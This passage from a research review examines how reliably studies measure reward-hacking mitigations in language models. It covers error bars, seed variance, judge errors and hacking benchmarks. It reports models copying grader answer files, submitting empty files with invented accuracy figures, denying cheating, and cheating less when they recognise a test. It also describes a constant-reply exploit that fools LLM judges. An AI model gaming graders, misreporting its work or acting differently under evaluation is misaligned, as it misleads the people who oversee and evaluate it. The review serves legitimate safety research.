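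The test prompts also closely resembled the Countdown-Code prompts, with the same two files and similar instructions. Ward and colleagues tried five versions that differed more. In one, the model could see the tests but not edit them. Before the forget adapter was removed, the model copied the expected answers in 40.6% of LeetCode responses in this version. In the other four, it hacked about as often as before reinforcement learning, so there was almost no learned hacking to remove. Removing the forget adapter in these four versions lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

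## How large and how certain the measured gains are

Many of the OOD effects in the studies above are only a few percentage points. Researchers often measured them on a few hundred prompts, after training each model once. Chance can produce differences of that size, so a gain reported without an uncertainty estimate should not count as evidence of lasting protection.

### Relative and absolute gains

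An absolute gain is the new score minus the old one, in percentage points. A relative gain divides that difference by the old score. AutoRule's 28.6% gain on AlpacaEval is its 4.8-point lead over the best baseline divided by that baseline's 16.8% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate on the same prompts against a weaker opponent, the SFT model, rose from 72.7% to 77.0%, an absolute gain of 4.3 points and a relative gain of 5.9%. The absolute gains are nearly equal, but the relative gains differ almost fivefold because the starting scores differ.

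AutoRule's relative increase in wins over the baseline was larger against GPT-4 Turbo than against the SFT model, but its reduction in losses was smaller, at 5.8% against GPT-4 Turbo and 15.8% against the SFT model. The number of wins per loss, which takes both outcomes into account, rose by 36% against GPT-4 Turbo and by 26% against the SFT model, so the improvement was broadly similar against both.

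The size of the gains also depends on the baseline. Wang and Xiong compare AutoRule with the best baseline in each column, which was GRPO with length control against GPT-4 Turbo and plain GRPO against the SFT model. With plain GRPO as the baseline, the gain against GPT-4 Turbo would be 6.5 points, or 43%. Their other headline gains are small in absolute terms. The 1.7% gain on UltraFeedback is 1.3 points, and the 6.1% gain on the second turn of MT-Bench is 0.45 on a ten-point scale.

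Relative reductions can also overstate a mitigation's benefit when hacking is rare. The penalties that Tarek and Beheshti applied to medical questions cut Qwen's OOD hacking rate from 45% to 20%, a relative reduction of 56%. A drop from 4.5% to 2% would be the same relative reduction but would prevent only a tenth as many hacks.

### Error from a limited number of prompts

Suppose a model hacks on a randomly chosen prompt with probability p. Score each response 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. A score differs from its mean by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p, so its variance is

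p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The same formula applies to win rates. For the difference between two models with independent errors, the variances add:

SE of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The measured difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that covers the true difference in about 95% of repeated samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for language models and recommends reporting the standard error next to every score.

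AutoRule's curves for two passes of training are based on 128 prompts. With win rates near 20%, each score has a standard error of √(0.16/128), or 3.5 points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of 5.0 points, so the 5-point lead in those curves is only one standard error. The main results are more precise because they use all 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The next table applies the same formula to those results and to the medical results. A positive difference favours the mitigation.

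| Result | Prompts | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRule, training curves, against GPT-4 | 128 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | −5 to 15 |
| AutoRule, against GPT-4 | 805 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 to 8.6 |
| AutoRule, against SFT | 805 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 to 8.5 |
| Qwen penalties, in-distribution | 200 | 18 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 11 to 25 |
| Qwen penalties, OOD | 200 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 16 to 34 |
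| Llama penalties, in-distribution | 200 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | −0.4 to 10 |
| Llama penalties, OOD | 200 | −4 | 4.7 | −0.8 | −13 to 5 |

Sampling error can't plausibly explain Qwen's improvement. For Llama, the OOD result is compatible with a fairly useful penalty and with a harmful one.

The fraction of protection retained is less certain than either effect, because it combines the errors of both. When both effects are several standard errors from zero, its standard error is approximately

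SE(F) = F × √((SE_OOD/E_OOD)² + (SE_in/E_in)²)

For Qwen, F is 25/18, or 1.39, with a standard error of 0.36. The interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1, so the penalties' effect OOD may be anywhere from about a third smaller than their in-distribution effect to about twice as large. For Llama, the in-distribution effect is barely distinguishable from zero, so F is almost uninformative.

Tarek and Beheshti report a ± value beside Qwen's hacking rates without explaining it. For the rate of 0.23, the value is 0.42, which matches √(0.23 × 0.77), so it is probably the standard deviation of the individual yes-or-no results. Dividing it by √200 gives the standard error of the rate, 0.03.

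### Why the AutoRule figures are approximate

A length-controlled win rate averages fitted probabilities, which vary less than wins and losses with the same mean. Miller notes that the yes-or-no formula tends to overstate the error for fractional scores. But the formula also omits the uncertainty in the length correction, which comes from a model fitted to the same responses. A bootstrap would account for both effects. It draws 805 prompts at random with replacement, refits the correction, recalculates the win rate and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting win rates estimates the standard error.

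The calculation also treats the two models as if they had answered different prompts. They answered the same ones, and a prompt that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other. If the scores have correlation ρ across prompts, the standard error of the difference becomes

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

With ρ = 0.5, the standard error of AutoRule's lead over the baseline on the 805 prompts falls from 2.0 points to 1.4, which makes the lead about 3.5 standard errors. That value of ρ is a reasonable guess, because Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score, as ρ = 0.5 implies. Win rates against a fixed opponent may behave differently from the scores in that study. On 128 prompts, pairing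 would still leave a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 5-point lead in the training curves would be only 1.4 standard errors.

AutoRule's consistent lead over the baselines along those curves may be weaker evidence than it seems, because every checkpoint answered the same 128 prompts. If those prompts happened to suit AutoRule, they did so every time. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same prompt differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of test prompts, and points out that a training curve shows only prediction noise. Whether this matters depends on which kind of noise is larger. In an example with 500 software tasks, the data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise, and averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised a difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

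Prediction noise can be very large on small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points, with the widest spread on sets of 30 and 40 problems. Many gains that other researchers had credited to reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell within the range of scores the model got before that training. The paper recommends averaging at least ten evaluation runs on such tests, which reduces prediction noise but doesn't make a set of 30 problems more representative.

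### Variation between training runs

The error estimates so far apply to particular sets of weights. They help predict whether two trained models would still differ on new prompts, but not whether training again with the same method would produce the same gain, because a new seed changes the order of the data and the responses the model happens to sample.

*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) tests a change to GRPO for models that read images. It reports an average out-of-distribution gain of 1.5 points from a single run and cautions that its significance tests compare "specific checkpoints, not seed distributions". In a check with two seeds, one showed a clear gain (p = 0.0007) and the other a doubtful one (p = 0.090). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

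Repeating a run with different seeds can overturn one finding and support another. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a variant of GRPO solved 8.6% of competition mathematics problems on the first attempt in the main run, compared with 7.6% for ordinary GRPO. With two other seeds, ordinary GRPO did better (8.4% against 8.3%, and 8.7% against 8.2%). But with all three seeds, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 2.3 to 4.4 percentage points higher for the variant.

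Published estimates of the standard deviation between runs, σ, vary widely. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) trained small models in 84 configurations with two seeds each. The two runs of a configuration differed by 0.90 points on average, and for normally distributed noise the expected difference is 1.13σ, so σ is about 0.80 points. In one setting, *PRIOR* (2026) found a σ of 1.08 points for accuracy across five benchmarks together but 3.36 for one of the five, so an average over several tests can hide large variation on a single test. Three supervised fine-tuning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) spanned 7.7 points, which suggests a σ of about 4.5. Verma (2026) gives a σ of about 5 points in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on reinforcement learning with a few graphics cards.

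Wang and Xiong list a single seed, 42, for every method. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, comparing two single runs adds 2σ² to the sampling variance of their difference. In an unpaired comparison, AutoRule's 4.8-point lead is 2.0 standard errors if σ is 1 point, 1.4 if σ is 2, and 0.7 if σ is 5. The OOD gain is therefore fairly robust to sampling error, but variation between seeds, which was not measured, could still account for it.

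In the Rubric Dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues ran one medical setting twice, and the late scores differed by 3.1 points. That suggests a σ of 2 or 3 points, though a single pair gives a very imprecise estimate. With that much variation, no single gain on HealthBench-Hard is convincing, but the pattern across runs is better evidence. When the two dropout settings are averaged, dropout improved the late score for all six combinations of model size and test. If dropout had no effect and the six results were independent, they would all go the same way only about 3% of the time.

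Hacking rates are harder to measure than accuracy because many runs either hack heavily or hardly at all. In *Steering RL Training*, most coding runs with a detector ended with either no hacking or a hacking rate of 40–60%. When the penalty relied on a detector whose labels were right 90% of the time, the hacking rate averaged 15%, but only one of the three runs had started hacking. The researchers warn that a single run would often have led them to the wrong conclusion. Their significance tests average the three runs before comparing problems, so they don't account for variation between seeds.

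When each run either hacks or doesn't, a few runs without hacking can't rule out a high hacking rate. If none of three runs hacks, the true rate could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate all three runs would avoid hacking 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If none of ten runs hacks, the limit falls to 26%. Wong and colleagues used ten seeds and found that the number of hacking runs fell from ten to six on easier coding problems. This is one of their larger differences, but it remains uncertain (p = 0.09 in an exact test).

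A sound analysis of repeated runs treats each run as one observation. The protocol in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) first averages the difference between two methods over prompts within each seed, then calculates the standard error from the five seed differences. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) does the same with three seeds, which gained 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, for a mean of 3.15 and a standard error of 0.35. Because three values give a poor estimate of the spread, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 1.64 to 4.65 points. It excludes zero despite the small number of seeds because the runs agreed closely.

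### Choosing the checkpoint and the comparison

When researchers report the best score among many checkpoints, that score is usually inflated by chance. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Verma describes a search agent that scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions. The same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0% when each set had 500 questions. With 36 questions and a score near 50%, the 95% interval extends 16 points either way, which is wider than most gaps between neighbouring checkpoints. Researchers can avoid the selection bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

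The measured gain also depends on the stage of training. Rubric Dropout's largest gain, 7.0 points on ResearchQA, is an average over steps 400 to 600, and at the peak the same setting gained only 2.3 points. Yang and colleagues used the same window for every run, so they couldn't pick a favourable moment for each method. Averaging over the window also reduces prediction noise, but it doesn't reduce the variation between seeds.

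*MLToolBench* (2026) follows a stricter procedure, training agents for machine learning work with three seeds per method and testing only the final checkpoint of each run. Its method, SPICE, outperformed training on an outcome-only reward by 20.8 points in-distribution and 5.0 points out-of-distribution, and every SPICE run beat every comparison run on both tests. These gains are in task success rather than protection from hacking, but the design would suit a study of mitigations.

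Testing many measures and emphasising one has a similar effect to picking the best checkpoint. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore corrects for every comparison that researchers ran. One option is Holm's procedure, which sorts m p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. AutoRule's lead of 2.4 standard errors against GPT-4 corresponds to p = 0.014. If each of the four measures in its main results counts as a comparison, the first threshold is 0.0125, slightly below that p-value. With pairing at ρ = 0.5, the p-value would fall well below the threshold. The correction is also somewhat strict here, since AutoRule had the highest score on all four measures.

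The choice of measure can change which method ranks first. Verma compared four ways of stabilising training. One ranked first by validation accuracy at step 40 but last by the highest training reward within 100 steps, partly because its run never finished. Verma recommends choosing the measure and the length of training before the comparison starts, and prefers a held-out score to the training reward.

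### Errors made by model judges

Most of the OOD results depend on a language model to decide which response is better or whether a response is a hack. Suppose a judge catches a share t of the hacks and wrongly flags a share f of the honest responses. If the true hacking rate is h, the measured rate is

th + f(1 − h) = f + (t − f)h

If a judge flags a fraction t of the responses that hack and a fraction f of those that don't, the measured difference in hacking rate between two runs is t − f times the true difference. For Ren and colleagues' panel of judges, t is 0.61 and f is 0.17, so a true fall of 25 percentage points would appear as 11. This error makes a mitigation look weaker than it is, provided t and f are the same for both runs. But if the mitigation teaches the model to hide its hacks, t is lower for the mitigated run, and the measured benefit can be too large.

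A judge's verdicts also depend on which model does the judging and how its prompt is worded. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors, which ignore both, were 53–70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology, so the correct errors were two to three times as large. Adding test prompts shrinks the sampling error but not the judge's error, so the ordinary confidence interval becomes narrower and misses the true value more often. Using several judges and several wordings of the judge's prompt reduces the judge's error.

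### How many prompts and seeds a 5-point effect requires

Suppose that an unmitigated model hacks on 20% of OOD prompts and a mitigation lowers this to 15%. A study should have a good chance, say 80%, of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For it to do so in 80% of studies, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. The true difference δ must therefore be 2.8 standard errors, and solving for the number of prompts gives

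n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 prompts. Pairing with ρ = 0.5 halves this to about 450. If the hacking rates were 50% and 45%, the larger variance would raise the requirement to about 1,560 prompts, or 780 with pairing. With a judge as error-prone as Ren and colleagues' panel, the fall from 20% to 15% would appear as a fall of 2.2 points, and detecting it without pairing would take about 6,000 prompts.

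By the same reasoning, the 200 medical questions could reliably detect an OOD change for Llama only if it was about 13 points or more. All these figures assume that the prompts are unrelated. Several versions of one problem carry less information than the same number of separate problems. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

The number of seeds depends on σ. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in simulated grid worlds, gives a formula that combines variation between runs with noise on individual tasks. Adapted to this example, the number of seeds per condition is

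S = 2.8² × (2σ² + w/n) / δ²

where w is the variance, on a single prompt, of the difference between a mitigated and an unmitigated run. With the hacking rates above and ρ = 0.5, w is about 0.145. The table gives S, with a minimum of two.

| σ between runs | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 points | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 points | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 points | 18 | 17 | 16 |

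In practice, each entry needs one or two more seeds, because researchers have to estimate the spread from the same few runs. When σ is 5 points, using 25 times as many prompts saves only two seeds. Verma's calculation, which leaves prompts out, likewise gives 16 seeds for a 5-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain. The formula also treats the prompts as fixed, so extra seeds can't make up for a test too small to represent its domain.

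If σ is about 2 points, a study needs roughly 1,000 prompts and five seeds per condition. Yang and colleagues had that many prompts on HealthBench-Hard but mostly one seed per setting. Wong and colleagues had ten seeds, but their test prompts were in-distribution.

The table doesn't apply when some runs hack often and others never do. If half of the runs hack on 50% of prompts and the rest never hack, σ is 25 points, and detecting a 5-point change in the average would take almost 400 seeds per condition. Researchers can realistically detect only much larger effects, such as a drop from 90% to 30% in the share of runs that hack, which takes about ten seeds per condition.

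## What a single benchmark can show

Suppose a study uses enough prompts and seeds to rule out chance, and the mitigated model still does better than the unmitigated one on an OOD benchmark. To conclude that the mitigation gives lasting protection against reward hacking, a reader has to accept four further premises:

- The benchmark differs from the training data in the way that matters for the claim.
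- Its grader doesn't share the training grader's biases.
- It gives the model a chance to hack and records whether the model takes it.
- Results on it predict results in other settings.

Each of these fails in some published case. AutoRule's lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 is a convenient example to check them against, even if we ignore how much of that lead comes from brevity.

### New prompts of a familiar kind

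AlpacaEval's instructions come from a different source than AutoRule's training prompts, but both are mostly single requests for general help. A behaviour that appears only in long tasks with tools would not show up on either. For example, the safety training that Dubiński and colleagues discuss removed misbehaviour on chat tests but left up to 70% of it on some agentic tests.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to recognise reward hacking in transcripts from six public datasets. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random hack a higher score than a random clean response, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.997 on new prompts from the same six datasets. When they left one dataset out of training and tested on that one, the average over the six was 0.895, and two datasets came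 out below 0.75. Testing only on new prompts from the old sources would have made the problem look nearly solved. A detector isn't a mitigated model, but such a test could overstate a mitigation's robustness in the same way.

### Graders with the same weaknesses

AutoRule derives its rules from UltraFeedback preferences, which are GPT-4 ratings, and a GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval. A rule that captures a quirk in how GPT-4 rates responses would therefore raise both the training reward and the test score.

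*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows the extreme case of a judge's weakness with a "null model" that returns the same text for every instruction. The text imitates the layout of the judge's prompt, which confuses the judge about what it is comparing, and the researchers tuned part of it by random search. This constant reply had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, four times AutoRule's 21.6% against the same opponent, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

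Zheng and colleagues assumed they could not see the 805 test instructions, and tuned the reply on other public instructions. The test prompts were therefore out-of-distribution, but the exploit still carried over almost perfectly because the judge stayed the same.

Rewording the judge's template and filtering out improbable text did not reliably stop the attack. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) later reported much simpler exploits in judges that supply training rewards, which often accepted answers with no content, even a bare colon, as correct. Training a judge on such answers, labelled as wrong, greatly reduced these errors. Like a penalty for a specific hack, this fix covers the kind of answer that the developers thought to include.

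An ordinary training run is unlikely to produce the null model's text, so the result doesn't discredit every AlpacaEval score. Anyone who read a few responses would also notice that they were all the same. A mild bias shared by the training grader and the test grader is harder to spot, and is a more realistic worry for claims about mitigations.

### Scores that count hacks as successes

AlpacaEval has no files to edit or tests to rewrite, so a model can exploit only the judge, and the benchmark cannot show whether protection against test tampering carries over. A benchmark also shows little about a mitigation if models rarely exploit its loopholes. The leading models that Roth and colleagues tested hacked at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie, so a mitigation could lower their hacking rate by at most 2 percentage points.

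A loophole that models often use can also go unnoticed if the benchmark score counts only passes. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every transcript. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions and reading the answer files from the test infrastructure. A mitigation that stopped all the cheating without improving the models' skills would have looked like a failure on this benchmark, because the average score would have fallen by about 15 points.

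The audit also covered two stricter prompts. The strictest, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure, so checking only for web searches would have exaggerated the improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, so that undetected cheating doesn't inflate them.

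### Settings that bring hacking back

Nearly all the benchmarks in this field test one model working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, many of which could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely hacked alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's hack, and 94% did so when the record marked that hack as accepted. The effect persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted hack hacked again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

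Even after an AI reviewer rejected their teammate's hack, 34% of agents still hacked. A mitigation could therefore pass every test on a single agent and fail when the same model works with other agents.

Memory has a similar effect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. The models often started hacking only after several games, and once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again. A test that clears the model's memory before each prompt would miss much of this hacking.

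### Benchmarks that measure hacking directly

Several recent benchmarks avoid the problem of hidden hacks by recording the hack itself. They differ in whether the loophole arises naturally from the task or was added by the researchers.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses fairly natural shortcuts. Its four families of tasks cover work such as searching server logs and building a small machine learning model, and some tasks are chained so that each step needs the previous step's output. The benchmark detects six kinds of exploit by applying fixed rules to the log of commands and file accesses. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. It found a grader's file with the answers and copied them in two calls. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero found that the submission checker never opened the trained model, so it submitted an empty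 file with invented accuracy figures.

Hacking rates on this benchmark ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning afterwards, hacked in 0.6% of cases. The two DeepSeek models differ in their whole post-training, so the comparison links reinforcement learning with hacking but doesn't isolate it as the cause. Each model received 40 separate tasks and 35 chains, for a total of 180 tasks. The DeepSeek percentages match 25 hacks and 1 hack out of 180. If that is the denominator, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, or more if tasks in the same chain tend to have the same outcome.

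A low hacking rate can also come from the environment rather than the model. When the benchmark's designer closed off the shortcuts, for example by removing the grader's files, the same models' hacking rate fell by 5.7 percentage points (a relative reduction of 87.7%) without reducing task success.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* instead adds a simulated file system and planted loopholes to text-based games. It flags any use of a planted loophole, so no judge has to interpret the transcript. The main comparison covers 12 models, 21 games and four kinds of hack. The table covers five of those models and three of those kinds of hack, and gives the share of three-game sessions in which a model hacked at least once.

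| Model | Read a hidden solution | Exploited a bug in the game | Read the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% |

Each model played only 25 sessions with a planted bug, so the differences in the middle column are little larger than chance would produce. The outer columns are more informative. o3 read hidden solutions far more often than GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in most sessions and o3 never did. Across all 12 models, the correlation between these two rates is only 0.18. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.68, which rules out a very close link but not a moderate one.

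Roth and colleagues applied the same approach to Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 realistic programming and system administration tasks, by planting the folder of solutions and tests described earlier. Five models each attempted the tasks under five prompts: the plain task, a general warning not to exploit vulnerabilities, a hint that the environment might leak information, a ban on using solution or test files, and a ban on reading the folder. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the model opened a planted file.

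| Model | Plain task | General warning | Hint of a leak | Files banned | Folder banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

A developer who doesn't know the loophole can use only the general warning, which roughly halved hacking in four of the models. The near-zero rates came from prompts that hinted at the loophole or named it. A study that reported only the last two columns would greatly overstate how well instructions protect against unknown hacks. Gemini's rise from 47.7% to 59.8% is only 1.6 standard errors, so the warning may have had no effect on it.

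The rates cover only the planted files, so Roth and colleagues call them a lower bound. But they may also be too high, because the note in the folder describes the files without forbidding their use. In one run with the plain task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to redo the work without them. The benchmark counts this as a hack, though many users would not.

### Detectors on unfamiliar sources

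Most tests have no planted files, so researchers need a language model to find the hacks. If that detector is less accurate on the OOD test than on the training tasks, comparing the two hacking rates is misleading.

Quan and colleagues combined relevant parts of 11 public datasets into one benchmark of 92,761 entries. They then tested language models with no special training as detectors on 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached an AUROC of 0.962 and labelled 93.1% of transcripts correctly. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35% of the clean transcripts.

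On MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of long transcripts with tool use, the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other four datasets. The share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. MALT and TRACE also differ from the other datasets in length, labelling and types of hack, so tool use may not be the cause.

Whatever the cause, a drop of this size can make a mitigation appear to lose protection that it kept. By the earlier formula for judge errors, if the catch rate falls by 25 points and nothing else changes, a true protective effect of 20 points looks 5 points smaller on the OOD test than it would have with the original catch rate.

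Fine-tuning a detector does not reliably improve it on new data. In experiments that held out each of six datasets in turn, fine-tuning raised AUROC on five of them, by between 0.005 and 0.239, but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on the sixth, *School of Reward Hacks*. Transfer between response formats was worse. A detector trained on multiple-choice items scored 0.999 on new multiple-choice items but 0.492 on free-form transcripts, which is no better than guessing. Researchers who use a detector on a new benchmark should therefore check it against human labels there, as Khalifa and colleagues did separately for HumanEval and LeetCode.

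### Differences between model families

The choice of model can determine the result even before a mitigation is applied. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of coding exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of cases, while the Qwen model exploited fewer than 5%.

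The two models were thus about equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS used them without being asked. A mitigation tested on the Qwen model with these problems could show a protective effect of at most 5 points.

This doesn't make Qwen models safe in general. In Ward and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code raised a Qwen3-8B model's hacking rate on HumanEval from 1.4% to 29.2%. The training method, model size and similarity between training and test prompts all differed from EleutherAI's set-up. Measuring the unmitigated hacking rate for each combination of model and test is safer than assuming that a model family has a fixed tendency to hack.

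### What one benchmark is good for

Relying on a single benchmark still has advantages. If every research group designs its own OOD tests, nobody can compare their mitigations. AlpacaEval uses fixed prompts, a fixed opponent and a fixed judge, so readers can compare AutoRule with methods from other papers. A familiar benchmark also has known faults, such as a bias toward longer responses, which readers can correct for because other researchers have measured it.

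Cost is a weaker reason to use only one benchmark than it used to be. Roth and colleagues spent about $2,500 on 2,225 runs with leading models, or roughly $100 for each combination of model and prompt. Adding an existing test usually costs far less than repeating the reinforcement learning with new seeds, although building a good new test is expensive.

Results on one benchmark may also help predict results on others if hacking reflects a general tendency. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek V4 Pro, suggests that a general propensity may explain why bad behaviour is correlated across tasks, but notes that a common cause, such as the developer's priorities, could also explain it. The weak correlation in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* is a reason not to rely heavily on such predictions, and a correlation across models doesn't show that a mitigation that works on one task will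 work on another.

A single benchmark is most useful for refuting a claim. "This mitigation works on all coding tasks" is false if the mitigation fails on one, provided that the unmitigated model hacks on that task and the measurement is sound. For example, Ward and colleagues' penalty looked promising on HumanEval but removed less than half of the training-induced hacking on LeetCode. The LeetCode result alone refutes the claim that the penalty restores a model to its original hacking rate across coding tasks.

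Success is much less informative. Suppose that a mitigation works in a share r of all relevant settings, and researchers test it in k settings chosen at random. It passes all of them with probability r^k. The lowest r that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level is

r = 0.05^(1/k)

If a mitigation works in the one setting tested, the share of all settings in which it works, r, could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. If it works in all of 5 settings, the lower limit on r is 55%, and with 10 settings it is 74%. Raising the limit to 95% takes 59 settings. Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume settings are chosen at random, and researchers choose benchmarks for convenience.

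### Leading models

On 1 December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results. The launch led to news reports that new OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. For reward hacking, the tracker covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

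| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the top few models is uncertain, though they clearly cheated less than the models at the bottom of the table. The table also suggests progress within companies. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 10 percentage points less than Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though a Flash model may not be a fair predecessor. These results don't measure the effect of any mitigation, because the developers changed many things between versions and the tracker has no copies of the models trained without protection.

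Other tests have produced less favourable results. AISI ran five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that all five had cheated and most denied it when asked. This doesn't contradict Gray Swan's results, because the models are older than the best in Gray Swan's table and the tasks are different in kind.

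Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are tied in Gray Swan's table, but they differed on another benchmark of tempting shortcuts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports early results in which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments. In some flagged runs, the grader seemed at first to have made a mistake, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

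The same post describes a small experiment on one of the environments where Fable 5.2 did cheat. When peralice added "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." to the start of the prompt, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. On a Terminal-Bench task with unintended scoring flaws, Fable 5.2 seemed to exploit the grader about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The post calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a couple of days' work.

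The obvious explanation is that Fable 5.2 behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. A more innocent explanation is that the added line hints at what the user wants, much as Roth and colleagues' general warning did. Under either explanation, a model that recognises a test without being told could hack less often in that test than in ordinary use.

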